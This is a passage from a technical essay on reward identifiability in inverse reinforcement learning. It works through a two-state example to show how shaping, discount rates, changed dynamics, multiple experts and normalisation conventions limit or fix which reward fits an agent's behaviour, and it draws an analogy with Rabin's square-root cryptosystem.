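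Skalse and colleagues proved the matching result for the noisily rational planner. Skalse and Abate report that earlier work had not covered this case. The planner's most probable action in a state is the best one, and the other probabilities show how much worse each alternative is. If two rewards agree on these shortfalls in every state, shaping the first by the difference in state values gives it the same action values as the second. Action values determine expected rewards, so the shaped reward then agrees with the second in expectation.

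The same changes are harmless for both noisy planners, but a given policy can lead to different candidate sets under the two. For the noisily rational planner, the simplest reward in the set is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for every other action. It differs from the log-policy by an amount that may vary from state to state. In the small world the two sets are the same, because the agent picks the better action equally often at A and at B.

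### Counting what is left over

With |S| states and |A| actions, a reward function that depends on the state and the action consists of |S||A| numbers. The policy gives |A| probabilities in each state, but they must sum to 1, so only |A| − 1 of them are independent, or |S|(|A| − 1) across all states. That leaves |S| free numbers, one for each state, and these are the state values. Cao and colleagues use this count to explain their theorem informally.

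In the small world there are four reward numbers and two facts, which leaves two numbers free. On a grid of 100 squares with four moves from each, there are 400 reward numbers and 300 facts, which leaves 100 free. More actions would reduce the free share, which is 1/|A|, but 100 numbers would still be free. One of the free numbers is a constant that can be added to every reward, which corresponds to giving every state the same potential.

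More rewards fit the same behaviour if the reward may also depend on where an action leads. Suppose that going from A succeeds only half the time. A reward of 1 for trying has the same expected value as a reward of 2 for arriving and 0 for failing, and all three standard planners use only the expected value. Skalse and colleagues use the term S′-redistribution, where S′ is the next state, for any change that keeps the expected reward of each action in each state the same. A transition that never happens can therefore have any reward. In the original small world, staying at A never leads to B, so a reward of a million for reaching B that way would make no difference.

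Their full theorem is that either noisy planner determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution, and no further. In the small world, the reward now has eight numbers, and behaviour still fixes only two facts about them, which leaves six numbers free. Shaping accounts for two of these and redistribution for four. Cao and colleagues attach rewards to states and actions only, so redistribution does not arise in their theorem.

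### The same result in economics

Economists studied this problem before computer scientists did, under the name of dynamic discrete choice. Their agent always takes the best action, but its reward for each action includes a random extra that the agent can see and the economist can't. If the extras follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the agent's choices follow a softmax from the economist's point of view. Kang proves that, with matching units, this agent and the one with the unpredictability bonus have the same action values and the same policy. Nobody can tell the two agents apart from recordings of their states and actions, so a theorem about what we can infer from one agent's behaviour also applies to the other.

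Rawat and Rust credit Hotz and Miller (1993), Rust (1994), Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and the 1999 work on shaping with showing that a policy does not determine the reward. According to Kang, Magnac and Thesmar also had the exact result, that two rewards produce the same choices if and only if they differ by shaping. Cao and colleagues published their version 19 years later. They trace the underlying question to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a cost function by observing optimal control.

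Several 2026 papers restate the result, and some extend it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend it from finite sets of states and actions to general spaces, such as the continuous positions of a robot arm. Van der Laan and colleagues turn it into a statistical method that estimates the difference between two policies' scores from finite recordings, with confidence intervals, without deciding which reward is the true one. This works because shaping shifts every policy's score from a given starting state by the same amount, so the difference is the same for every reward in the family. At B, for example, staying beats shuttling by 1.33 under both R and R′.

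### The parallel with square roots

For any message that shares no factor with n, you can find all of Rabin's candidates by multiplying one root by each of the four square roots of 1 modulo n. Similarly, for a noisily rational agent whose rewards depend on states and actions, you can find all the candidate rewards by adding each possible shaping term to one of them. Both sets are cosets, which means they contain everything you can reach from a starting point by applying a fixed group of changes.

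The changes form a group because one can combine and undo them. Multiplying by 34 and then by 43 is the same as multiplying by 76, and shaping twice is the same as shaping once with the sum of the two potentials. The group is the same wherever one starts, so the candidate sets all have the same shape. In the small world, the four-dimensional space of rewards divides into parallel planes, one for each pair of probabilities the observer might find.

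| | Squaring modulo 77 | Noisily rational agent in the small world |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden input | 20 | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| Output | 15 | better action 73.1% of the time in each state |
| Changes with no effect | multiplying by 1, 34, 43 or 76 | shaping with any potentials at A and B |
| What the output leaves open | the sign modulo 7 and the sign modulo 11 | the level of the values at A and at B |
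| Candidate set | four numbers | a plane |

As the fourth row shows, squaring removes an independent sign for each prime factor, just as the softmax removes an independent level for each state. A modulus with three odd prime factors would normally give eight roots, and an environment with three states gives a three-dimensional candidate set. This seems to be more than a loose resemblance, since all the ambiguity in each case comes from a group of changes that one can describe before observing anything.

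### Four candidates and a continuum

Rabin's four roots differ in their signs, which have two possible settings each, while the rewards differ in their levels, which can be any real number. A receiver who guesses at random among the four roots is right one time in four, and two extra bits identify the correct root. A comparable guess among the rewards is impossible because nobody can choose evenly at random from an infinite plane. Identifying the reward exactly would take one real number for each state.

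The two problems also differ in their possible outputs. A receiver who gets the value 2 knows that something has gone wrong, because 2 is not a square modulo 77. But under either noisy planner, every policy that gives each action positive probability fits some reward, so an observer in a single environment cannot tell from such a policy that the assumed planner is wrong.

### Perfect agents

The candidate set has a different form when the agent is perfect. For this case, the theorem of Skalse and colleagues assumes that the agent takes every optimal action at least some of the time, so any action it never takes must be worse. A reward then fits if each state s can be given a number Ψ(s) such that the expected value of the reward plus γΨ(s′) equals Ψ(s) for every action the agent takes in s, and is smaller than Ψ(s) for every action it never takes there.

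In the small world the agent always goes at A and always stays at B. If Ψ is x at A and y at B, the reward must be exactly x − y/2 for A-go and exactly y/2 for B-stay. It can be anything below x/2 for A-stay and anything below y − x/2 for B-go. Eliminating x and y gives the two inequalities worked out for this world at the start, except that ties no longer count. (The zero reward therefore drops out, since an indifferent agent would sometimes stay at A.)

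All four reward numbers can now vary, within limits, so the candidate set is a solid four-dimensional region instead of a plane. Which changes are harmless also depends on the starting reward. Adding 0.75 to the reward for A-stay doesn't change the agent's behaviour under R, but under (0, 0, 1, 0), which also fits the perfect agent, it would make the agent stay at A. Shaping remains safe for both rewards, but it no longer accounts for the whole set, and the parallel with multiplying by 34 or 43 fails.

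An agent's mistakes help the observer. The rewards (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 2, 0) both fit the perfect agent's behaviour. Under either reward, a noisily rational agent with β = 1 would take the better action at A 62% of the time. At B, it would do so 82% of the time under the first reward and 97% under the second. An observer who sees the agent take the better action 73.1% of the time in both states can therefore reject both rewards. An observer who already knows β can also infer the scale of the reward, since doubling R would raise 73.1% to 88.1%. Knowing β is necessary because doubling R and halving β gives the same policy. Van der Laan and colleagues therefore set the temperature to 1 and measure rewards in the resulting units.

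Recordings of a perfect agent can reveal even less than its full policy would. If the agent starts at B, it stays there, and the observer never sees what it would do at A. The recording then rules out only rewards at A high enough to make leaving B worthwhile. A noisy agent eventually tries every action, so in the small world a long enough recording reveals its whole policy.

### Who can list the candidates

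An observer who knows a noisy agent's environment, discount rate, planner and policy can write down any number of rewards that fit the policy. For the planner with the unpredictability bonus, the observer takes the logarithms of the policy's probabilities, divides them by β, chooses some potentials and adds the shaping terms. This requires no secret and very little computation.

In Rabin's scheme, listing all four roots requires the secret primes, because two roots such as 20 and 13 are enough to factor 77. Two rewards from the same candidate set reveal no comparable secret, because their difference, R′ − R = (0, −2, 2, 4), reveals the potentials 0 and −4, which were chosen arbitrarily.

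The ambiguity in rewards therefore offers no security, and an observer gains little from computing more alternatives. The hard part is finding a reason to prefer one over the others.

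## Second view: the ambiguity is harmless when any matching reward will do

Often the observer does not need to choose among the candidates. R and R′ describe very different preferences, but both give the same best policy for the small world, which is to go at A and stay at B, so someone who only wants that policy can use either. On the second view, many uses of an inferred reward are like this, and in those cases looking for the one true reward is wasted effort.

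### Units, zero points and missing experiments

Some differences between rewards make no difference to behaviour anywhere. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states. Subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the agent's best choices stay the same. Dividing only changes the units, like counting in dollars instead of cents. Subtracting moves the zero point, which takes the same amount from the agent at every step whatever it does. (This is harmless only because the agent in this model never stops. If it could quit, a bonus for every step would be a reason to carry on.)

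Amin and Singh call this representational ambiguity. They prove that two rewards attached to states lead to the same best policies in every environment and at every discount rate exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. They also include the all-zero reward in this category, because no number of experiments with a perfect agent can rule it out.

Experimental ambiguity is ambiguity that remains because the observer has seen the agent in too few environments. In one of Amin and Singh's mazes, the agent always takes a shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x has a reward, or perhaps a second square y has a smaller one, which the agent picks up whenever a shortest path to x passes through y. Watching the agent in a maze with different walls can show which is true. One of their mazes would show that the agent prefers y if x is at least 11 steps away and y is at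 most 4 steps away.

Both kinds occur in the small world. For the noisily rational agent, giving A and B the same potential is representational, and giving them different potentials, as in R′, is experimental. On the grid of 100 squares, 1 of the 100 free numbers is representational and the other 99 are experimental, so the ambiguity is more than a matter of units. If it is harmless, that must be because of how the observer intends to use the reward.

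### A test for each use

Skalse and colleagues propose a test for when the ambiguity is harmless. A data source, such as the policy of a noisily rational agent, is sufficient for a use, such as computing the best policy, if any two rewards that would produce the same data also give the same result in that use. If f maps rewards to data and g maps rewards to results, then f(R₁) = f(R₂) must imply g(R₁) = g(R₂). The observer can then pick any reward that fits the data, because the true reward also fits and gives the same result.

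The ambiguity tolerance of a use is the range of wrong candidates that would still give the right result. For example, a wall clock reads the same at 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., which doesn't matter for timing an egg but does for catching a train.

The ambiguity in Rabin's function is harmless for signatures, where any of the four roots will do, but not for decryption, where the result is the message itself. Even two candidates would leave the recipient unsure which message was sent.

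When the test fails, anything computed from the same data also cannot resolve the ambiguity. For example, if two rewards give the same action values but different results in some use, any policy computed from those values will be the same for both.

### Planning in the same environment

When an observer watches a noisily rational agent in some environment, computing the best policy for that same environment passes the test. So does the more demanding task of ranking all policies from best to worst, because neither shaping nor redistribution changes their order. Skalse and Abate therefore find the ambiguity unproblematic here, provided the agent plans as the observer assumes.

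A perfect agent's behaviour reveals the best policy, but usually not how the other policies rank. R and (0, −1, 2, 0) both fit the agent that goes at A and stays at B. Starting from A, shuttling back and forth is worth 1.33 under R and −1.33 under the other reward, while never leaving A is worth 0 under both, so the two rewards rank these inferior plans in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues point out that this could matter in practice, because training methods often stop at a policy that isn't the best.

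Even for finding the best policy, the ambiguity is harmless only if the perfect agent takes every optimal action some of the time. Without that assumption, a reward of zero everywhere also fits the agent's behavior. Every action is optimal under that reward, so someone who planned with it might do anything.

Most other data sources that Skalse and colleagues examine also pass. They include recordings labelled with their total reward, and comparisons in which a person says which of two recordings is better but sometimes makes mistakes, more often when the two are close. Comparisons without mistakes can fail. Suppose a safe action earns 1, a gamble earns 3 or 0 with equal chance, and nothing happens afterwards. A flawless judge ranks winning above the safe action and the safe action above losing, and would do the same if winning earned only 1.5. But the gamble's average reward would then fall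 from 1.5 to 0.75, making the safe action the better choice. If the judge sometimes made mistakes, the two cases could be told apart by how often they preferred winning to the safe action. With β = 1, they would do so 88% of the time if winning earned 3, and 62% if it earned 1.5.

The reward can also help predict how the agent will respond to a known charge. Suppose someone adds a toll to the trip from A to B. Under R, going from A is worth 2 minus the toll and staying there for good is worth 0, so a perfect planner stops travelling when the toll exceeds 2. R′ gives the same threshold, because the two rewards still differ only by a shaping term after the same toll is subtracted from both.

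The toll has to be in the same units as the reward, though, so the choice between dollars and cents sometimes matters. An observer who doesn't know β might infer 2R instead of R, and would then put the threshold at 4.

*When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026), an econometrics paper, reaches much the same condition as Skalse and colleagues. Data can determine a prediction in every case only if all models that fit equally well give the same prediction. Market shares meet this condition in the paper's examples, but levels of welfare and percentage changes in welfare generally do not. In the small world, for example, adding 1 to every reward in R changes no choice but raises the agent's best score from 2 to 4, so an improvement worth 1 becomes a gain of 25% instead of 50%.

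### A different discount rate

The main objection to the second view is that people usually infer a reward to use it in another environment. The view is most plausible in the original environment, where people least need an inferred reward.

Changing the discount rate can make two rewards that fit the same behavior favor opposite actions. Watching the noisy agent at a discount rate of 0.5 could never separate R = (0, 1, 1, 0) from R′ = (0, −1, 3, 4). At a discount rate of 0, only the immediate reward counts. Under R, it is still best to go at A and stay at B. Under R′, it is best to stay at A, since 0 beats −1, and to go at B, since 4 beats 3.

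| Discount rate | Best actions under R | Best actions under R′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | go at A, stay at B | go at A, stay at B |
| 0.25 | go at A, stay at B | all tied |
| 0 | go at A, stay at B | stay at A, go at B |

Other candidate rewards reverse the best actions after a much smaller change in the discount rate than the drop from 0.5 to 0. With a potential of −100 at B instead of −4, shaping turns R into (0, −49, 51, 100), and the best actions reverse once the discount rate falls below 0.49. More negative potentials at B bring the reversal as close to 0.5 as one likes.

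Shaping gives the agent extra reward now and takes it back later. The two amounts cancel at only one discount rate, so rewards that are interchangeable at that rate may not be at another. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises for any change in the discount rate, however small, unless the agent's actions don't affect where it goes next. They measure the distance between two rewards by how differently the rewards rank policies, on a scale from 0 to 1. At the new discount rate, every candidate set contains two rewards a distance of 1 apart.

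### Changed dynamics

The dynamics of an environment are the rules for what each action leads to. If rewards may depend on the next state, a change in the dynamics can do even more damage than a change in the discount rate. In the small world, the reward of a million for reaching B by staying at A was harmless because staying at A never led to B. If the floor becomes slippery and staying at A leads to B 1% of the time, the expected reward for staying rises by 10,000, and nothing the observer saw could have ruled out the reward of a million.

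The same trouble can arise with transitions that have happened before. Suppose a trip from A succeeds half the time and the observer knows that its expected reward is 1. One candidate gives 1 whether the agent arrives or not. Another gives −54 for arriving and 56 for failing, which also averages 1. If a road repair raises the success rate to 60%, the first candidate still gives 1, but the second now averages 0.6 × (−54) + 0.4 × 56 = −10.

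Skalse and colleagues prove that, however we assign a number to each action in each state, some reward fits the old behaviour perfectly and has exactly those numbers as its expected rewards in the new environment, wherever the dynamics differ. For each affected action, the rewards for its possible outcomes must average to the old value under the old probabilities and to the assigned number under the new ones. These two equations always have a solution because the two sets of probabilities differ. The learned reward is therefore essentially unconstrained in the parts of the environment that changed. The result covers all three standard planners.

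Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a robot on a slippery grid, where a move to the right is equally likely to take it straight right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right. A reward of −1 for landing straight right and 2 for landing on either diagonal averages 1, the same as a reward of 1 for all three. On a dry floor, where the robot always moves straight, moving right earns −1 under the first reward and 1 under the second. Training in a simulation whose floor is slightly more or less slippery than the real one causes the same problem.

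### Narrower classes of rewards

These results allow every possible reward, including ones that assign 56 to a failed journey. Ruling out extreme values helps. In the road example, if all rewards lie between 0 and 2, the expected reward for going is between 0.8 and 1.2 after the repair. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) proves a more general guarantee for bounded classes of rewards that depend on the state and the action. A reward inferred from a single noisy expert still leads to nearly optimal behaviour if the change in dynamics is small enough.

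If rewards can't depend on the next state, redistribution is ruled out and the theorem about changed dynamics no longer applies, but shaping is still possible. Suppose the door out of A is locked, so that going from A leaves the agent at A. Under R, trying the door has a reward of 1, so the agent should keep trying it. Under R′, the attempt has a reward of −1, so the agent should stay put.

A stricter assumption is that the reward depends only on the state. In the small world, the only candidates left are then (−1, −1, 1, 1) and versions of it with a constant added to all four numbers, so only representational ambiguity remains. The assumption does not narrow the candidates this far in every environment. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives a condition on the dynamics under which a state-only reward transfers when the observer infers it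 with adversarial IRL, a method that trains a reward model to distinguish the expert's behaviour from an imitator's.

Skalse and Abate warn that such restrictions help only if the true reward belongs to the chosen class. In the small world it does not, because R gives different rewards for staying and going in the same state. An observer who assumed a state-only reward would infer (−1, −1, 1, 1), up to a constant, and predict that the agent is indifferent everywhere at a discount rate of 0. At that rate, an agent with R and β = 1 would actually choose the better action 73.1% of the time. The restriction removes the ambiguity but yields the wrong reward, and the observer could not detect the error from the original behaviour.

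### Weaker goals

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for a reward whose best policy scores well in each environment on a fixed list, rather than one that works everywhere. Behaviour in one environment may be enough to find a reward that works in another if the best policies in both depend on largely the same parts of the reward, since ambiguity in the other parts doesn't matter.

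With several agents, relying on any matching reward may not be safe even in the same place. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey, reports that economists can predict the effect of an added charge, like the toll, in some models with one agent but not in the corresponding games. Each player's environment includes the other players' behaviour, so a charge that changes how they act also changes the dynamics that player faces.

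In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study a leader, such as a ranger patrol, who commits to a strategy, and a follower, such as a poacher, who responds to it noisily. The leader wants to infer the follower's reward to choose a better strategy. The inferred reward can differ from the true one as long as a leader who plans against the inferred follower does nearly as well against the real one. Bergerault et al. call this strategic identifiability.

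A leader who never varies the strategy may be unable to achieve even this goal. Suppose the rangers spend half their days in the north and half in the south, and poachers can't tell where they are on a given day. One poacher gets 2 where the rangers are absent and 0 where they are present. Another gets 1 regardless. Both average 1 in either place, so both divide their time evenly. If the rangers all moved north for good, the first poacher would mostly go south and the second would carry on as before. The rangers could have told these two apart by favouring one side, but Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games no fixed strategy is informative enough. However long the leader watches, no method can guarantee a better than even chance of bringing the leader's loss below a certain positive amount.

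The leader can regain a guarantee by varying its strategy. Bergerault and colleagues give a method that picks informative strategies one after another, assuming that the follower is noisily rational and that its reward is a weighted sum of known features. After an initial phase, the guaranteed limit on the leader's loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations, so four times as many observations roughly halve it. In a simulated anti-poaching task, the method about matched or beat every alternative, including some that had the advantage of data from an equilibrium of the game. The weaker goal is easier than finding the exact reward, but passive observation isn't enough to reach it. The leader has to see how the follower reacts to different conditions, an approach the third view applies more widely.

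### When only the reward itself will do

Acting well in conditions nobody can list in advance requires the most knowledge of the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite their earlier proof that for noisy experts, exact transfer to a full range of possible dynamics requires knowing the reward up to a constant. On the grid of 100 squares, that means determining all 99 experimental numbers. Their guarantee shows that nearly optimal behaviour after small changes requires less.

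Understanding a person's aims requires inferring their real preferences, even if nothing in the environment changes. Skalse and Abate distinguish this from imitation, where the inferred preferences needn't match the demonstrator's real ones as long as they help reproduce the behaviour. A health economist who wants to know how doctors weigh risk against benefit is like Rabin's receiver, who needs the message that was sent and can't use another number with the same square.

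## Third view: more observations or a fixed convention can single out the reward

A health economist who needs the doctors' real preferences can't get them from one pattern of treatment in one hospital. On the third view, she can either collect more observations under different conditions or fix some of the rewards by convention before she starts. Only the extra observations add evidence about the doctors, though papers often present the two options side by side.

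### A second ciphertext

Suppose the sender of the message 20 also sends it to someone whose public key is 57 = 3 × 19. The square is still 400, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 57. The four square roots of 1 modulo 57 are 1, 20, 37 and 56. The candidates from the original ciphertext were 13, 20, 57 and 64, and only 20 is in both sets.

Listing both sets requires both private keys, but an eavesdropper can recover the message without either. A message meant for both receivers has to be smaller than both keys, so its square is smaller than their product, 77 × 57 = 4,389. By the Chinese remainder theorem, exactly one number below 4,389 leaves remainder 15 modulo 77 and 1 modulo 57, so that number must be the square. The numbers that leave 15 modulo 77 are 15, 92, 169, 246, 323, 400 and so on, and the first that also leaves 1 modulo 57 is 400, whose ordinary square root is 20. For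 large keys, Euclid's algorithm finds the number without a search.

Cryptographers call this a broadcast attack, and senders can block this simple form by adding different random digits to each copy. In reward inference, nobody is trying to keep the input secret, so a second observation of the same hidden input is desirable.

Two ciphertexts also let the eavesdropper check whether both receivers were sent the same message. If the second receiver's message had been 2, the second ciphertext would have been 4. The number congruent to 15 modulo 77 and 4 modulo 57 is 631, which isn't a square, so the eavesdropper would know that the two messages were different.

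### A second discount rate

The small world works much the same way if the observer can watch at two discount rates. Changing one person's patience is hard, but two people with the same aims may differ in patience. Suppose β = 1 and both people go at A and stay at B 73.1% of the time, one with a discount rate of 0 and the other with 0.5. The unknown reward is again (a, b, c, d).

At a discount rate of 0, an action's value is just its reward, and 73.1% means a gap of 1, so b − a = 1 and c − d = 1.

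With a discount factor of 0.5, later rewards also affect the choice. Let V(A) and V(B) be the best scores from the two states. The gap between going and staying at A is (b − a) + (V(B) − V(A))/2, and the gap between staying and going at B is (c − d) + (V(B) − V(A))/2. Both gaps are 1, and so are b − a and c − d, so V(A) = V(B). The best plan is to go at A and then stay at B, which gives V(A) = b + V(B)/2 and V(B) = c + V(B)/2. Since V(A) = V(B), b must equal c.

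The reward is therefore (b − 1, b, b, b − 1), which is R with the constant b − 1 added to every entry. Each discount rate alone leaves a plane of candidates, and the two planes meet in a line. The reward R′ = (0, −1, 3, 4) is not on that line. At a discount rate of 0, an agent with R′ would go when at A, and stay when at B, only 26.9% of the time each.

As with the ciphertexts, the observer can also check the assumptions. Any noisy policy in a single environment fits some reward, but moving from 0 to 0.5 has to change the gap by the same amount at A and at B, namely (V(B) − V(A))/2. If the more patient person stayed at B 88.1% of the time but still went at A 73.1% of the time, no reward would fit both people. The observer would then know that some assumption had failed, though not which one. Perhaps the two don't share a reward, or one of them doesn't plan as the observer supposed.

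### When further observations are enough

Cao and colleagues proved the general result for the planner with the unpredictability bonus. They considered two agents with the same reward but different discount rates or environments. A wrong candidate reward fits both agents' policies only if its difference from the true reward is a shaping term in both settings. If only constants are shaping terms in both, the pair of settings is "value-distinguishing", and either the two policies determine the reward up to a constant or no reward fits both.

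This condition is awkward to check directly, so Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) replaced it with an equivalent calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The calculation uses a matrix with a row for each action in each state and a column for each state in each setting. Each entry is the amount that a potential of 1 in the column's state subtracts from the row's reward. For the small world at discount rates of 0 and 0.5, the matrix is:

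| | A, rate 0 | B, rate 0 | A, rate 0.5 | B, rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-stay | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A-go | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| B-stay | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B-go | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |

The rank of a matrix is the number of rows left after removing each row that can be built from the remaining ones. Here A-go minus A-stay equals B-stay minus B-go, so one row is redundant and the rank is 3. The two policies fix the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank is one less than twice the number of states, which here is also 3. With three experts, the matrix is larger and the required rank is one less than three times the number of states. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar rank test for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

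When only the discount rate varies, the test depends on how much the agent's actions affect where it goes next. If staying and going led to the same place, a patient agent and an impatient one would make the same choices, so watching both would give no more information about the reward than watching one.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee a usable answer from real data. Suppose the two discount rates are 0.5 and 0.49. The rank is still 3, but at 0.49 an agent with R goes at A 73.1% of the time and an agent with R′ does so 72.3% of the time. The observer would need about 12,000 recorded choices to be reasonably sure of this difference, whereas a few dozen would be enough at a discount rate of 0. Cao and colleagues note that stability generally depends on how far the equations are from being redundant. Rolland and colleagues add that small errors in the estimated rules of the environment can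 change the rank, so they derive a separate test for that case.

Some rewards stay hidden however many experts the observer watches. Suppose the state includes the weather, which changes regardless of what the agent does. Adding 1 to every reward on rainy days gives the agent a bonus that its choices can't affect, so its behaviour can't show whether it likes rain. Rolland and colleagues prove that any variable of this kind rules out full identification, even if the weather follows different patterns in different places. They note that such variables, including customer demand and share prices, are common in economics. The ambiguity matters if the agent later gets to choose its weather, for example by moving to a drier town.

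A deadline can take the place of a second discount rate. If an agent gets nothing extra at the end, it chooses its last move as if its discount rate were 0, because it has no future to plan for. Its earlier moves also take later rewards into account. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour before a known deadline determines the reward up to a constant, provided the reward doesn't change over time and the agent's possible routes are varied enough. In the small world, two moves starting from A are enough. The result fails if, for example, the agent has to alternate between morning states and evening states, because it then can't control the time of day.

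### Choosing what to observe

An observer who can design the environment needs few observations. Amin and Singh imagine an experimenter who can choose any environment, an agent that acts perfectly and a reward for each state. The experimenter first finds the best state through a knockout tournament, in which the agent chooses which state in each pair to stay in. A similar tournament finds the worst. Then, in every other state, the agent can either stay for good or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If the agent is indifferent at α = 0.3, that state is worth 0.7 on a scale where the worst is 0 and the best is 1. The experimenter finds the point of indifference by halving the range of α each time. Because one environment can include gambles for all the states at once, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the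 number of states and of the precision required.

Most experimenters can't send a mouse from one corner of a maze to the other at random, so in a simulation Amin and Singh allowed themselves only to add and remove walls on a 10 × 10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The best of 1,300 attempts to infer the rewards from a single maze got some square wrong by more than 5. They propose choosing mazes one at a time, always taking the one guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of candidate rewards. They prove that this rule does nearly as well as the best possible plan if it may use more mazes by a logarithmic factor.

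Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the experimenter vary the reward as well. A person has a lasting reward, for aims that stay the same from task to task, and each task adds a known reward. For a driver, the lasting reward might be for courtesy to other road users, and the task might be parallel parking. The known task reward also fixes the units of the lasting reward.

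If the learner can choose the tasks, it needs very few. Suppose all the lasting rewards lie between −1 and 1, and in each state the person can either stay or leave for a reference state whose reward is 0 by convention. If a state's lasting reward is 0.3, the person stays when there is no task reward, so the learner can infer that the lasting reward is at least 0. With a task reward of −0.5 in that state, the person leaves, so the lasting reward is at most 0.5. With a task reward of −0.25, the person stays, so the lasting reward is at least 0.25. Each task halves the range for all the states at once, so four tasks locate every reward to within 0.1, however many states there are.

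Usually the learner has to take the tasks as they come. In this version of the problem, the learner proposes a plan for each task, and the person demonstrates the right behaviour only if the plan falls short by more than a set tolerance ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that contains all the rewards still possible, and plans as if the reward at its centre were the true one. Each mistake rules out at least half of the ellipsoid, and the learner draws a smaller one around what remains. With d unknown rewards, the learner makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes.

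This guarantee is much weaker. For 100 states and a tolerance of 0.1, the bound in the proof is about 119,000 mistakes. Amin and colleagues also prove that an unfavourable sequence of tasks can force any method to make on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes, so some growth with the number of rewards is unavoidable. Avoiding mistakes is also easier than finding the reward. If the same task comes up every day, the learner can copy the first demonstration forever without learning anything more about the person.

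If the person gives a single recording instead of a complete policy and starts again from the beginning, they may never reach the situation in which the learner went wrong. Amin and colleagues therefore have the person take over at the point of the mistake.

### Comparing pieces of behaviour

Instead of demonstrating what to do, a person can compare two recordings and say which is better. Skalse and colleagues work out how much this reveals when the judge is noisy in a particular way. If the recordings have total discounted rewards G₁ and G₂, the judge prefers the second with probability

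e^(βG₂) / (e^(βG₁) + e^(βG₂)).

Suppose the judge can compare pieces of any length, including a single transition and an empty piece. With β = 1, the judge prefers one trip from A to B over the empty piece 73.1% of the time under reward R and 26.9% of the time under R′. The observer can have the judge compare every possible transition with the empty piece. Unlike any number of demonstrations, these comparisons determine the whole reward, including the constant, except for transitions that never occur.

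Complete runs reveal less about the reward. If every run starts at A and goes on forever, R and R′ give each run the same score, because shaping changes the score by an amount that depends only on the starting state, and for A that amount is zero. Runs that start at B distinguish the two rewards. Going from A to B and then staying there scores 2 under both, but staying at B from the start scores 2 under R and 6 under R′. A judge with R would pick each of these runs half the time, while a judge with R′ would pick the run from B 98% of the time. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, the only shaping complete runs can't rule out is shaping that gives all the starting states the same potential.

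As the gamble in the second view showed, a judge who never makes mistakes reveals less about the reward than one who sometimes does, because only the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart two rewards are. Skalse and colleagues prove that flawless comparisons never determine the scale of the reward. In some environments, such comparisons reveal only the order of the rewards and which are positive, negative or zero.

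Skalse and colleagues stress that the advantage of noise depends heavily on its exact form. A judge who clicks the wrong button one time in ten, however different the recordings are, reveals no more than a flawless one. Measuring how often a judge picks each recording also requires repeated judgements of the same pair.

Combining two kinds of data can also rule out more rewards than either does alone, provided each excludes some that the other leaves open. But Skalse and colleagues found that most of the sources they examined leave similar rewards open in a fixed environment, so they too suggest collecting data from several environments.

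### Fixing rewards in advance

An observer with only one pattern of behaviour can still single out one reward by adopting a convention. The standard convention in economics, which Kang traces to Magnac and Thesmar, fixes the reward of one action in each state at zero. The candidate rewards all have the form (1/β) log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ × (expected V(s′)), where V can assign any value to each state. Setting this expression to zero for one action in each state gives one equation per state, which is just enough to determine V and therefore the reward.

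If staying earns 0, the 73.1% policy at a discount rate of 0.5 and β = 1 gives −1.313 + V(A)/2 = 0 at A, so V(A) = 2.627. At B it gives −0.313 + V(B)/2 = 0, so V(B) = 0.627. The resulting reward is (0, 2, 0, −2), which describes an agent that likes going to B and dislikes going back. If going earns 0 instead, the same behaviour gives (−2/3, 0, 2/3, 0), which describes an agent that dislikes waiting at A and likes waiting at B.

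van der Laan and colleagues generalise this method by fixing the average reward in each state under any chosen mix of actions. One common choice is to make the rewards in each state add up to zero, which gives (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5) here.

Kang calls the zero-reward assumption "a normalization, not a restriction". This is right within the observed environment, because every noisy policy there fits some reward that obeys the assumption, so no behaviour there could contradict it. Behaviour can, however, contradict the assumption that rewards depend only on the state. In the small world, such a reward gives the same gap at A and at B, so the assumption would be false if an agent went at A 73.1% of the time and stayed at B 88.1% of the time.

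Even when a state-only reward fits, it may not be unique. Cao and colleagues give the exact condition the environment must meet for uniqueness, and Rolland and colleagues note that under the same condition, two discount rates are enough to identify a reward that may also depend on the action. Neither approach identifies the reward of the agent that alternates between morning and evening. Kang warns that adversarial IRL, which assumes state-only rewards, doesn't avoid this problem. Even when its training succeeds perfectly, it recovers only the logarithm of the agent's policy, and turning that into a reward requires further assumptions.

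### Preferring simple rewards

Other rules select the candidate that seems most natural. Ng and Russell's margin rule selects the reward that gives the observed policy the largest lead over the alternatives, but it left one of the small world's four rewards undetermined. Amin and Singh describe the usual remedy, a penalty λ on the size of each reward, which favours rewards that are mostly zero.

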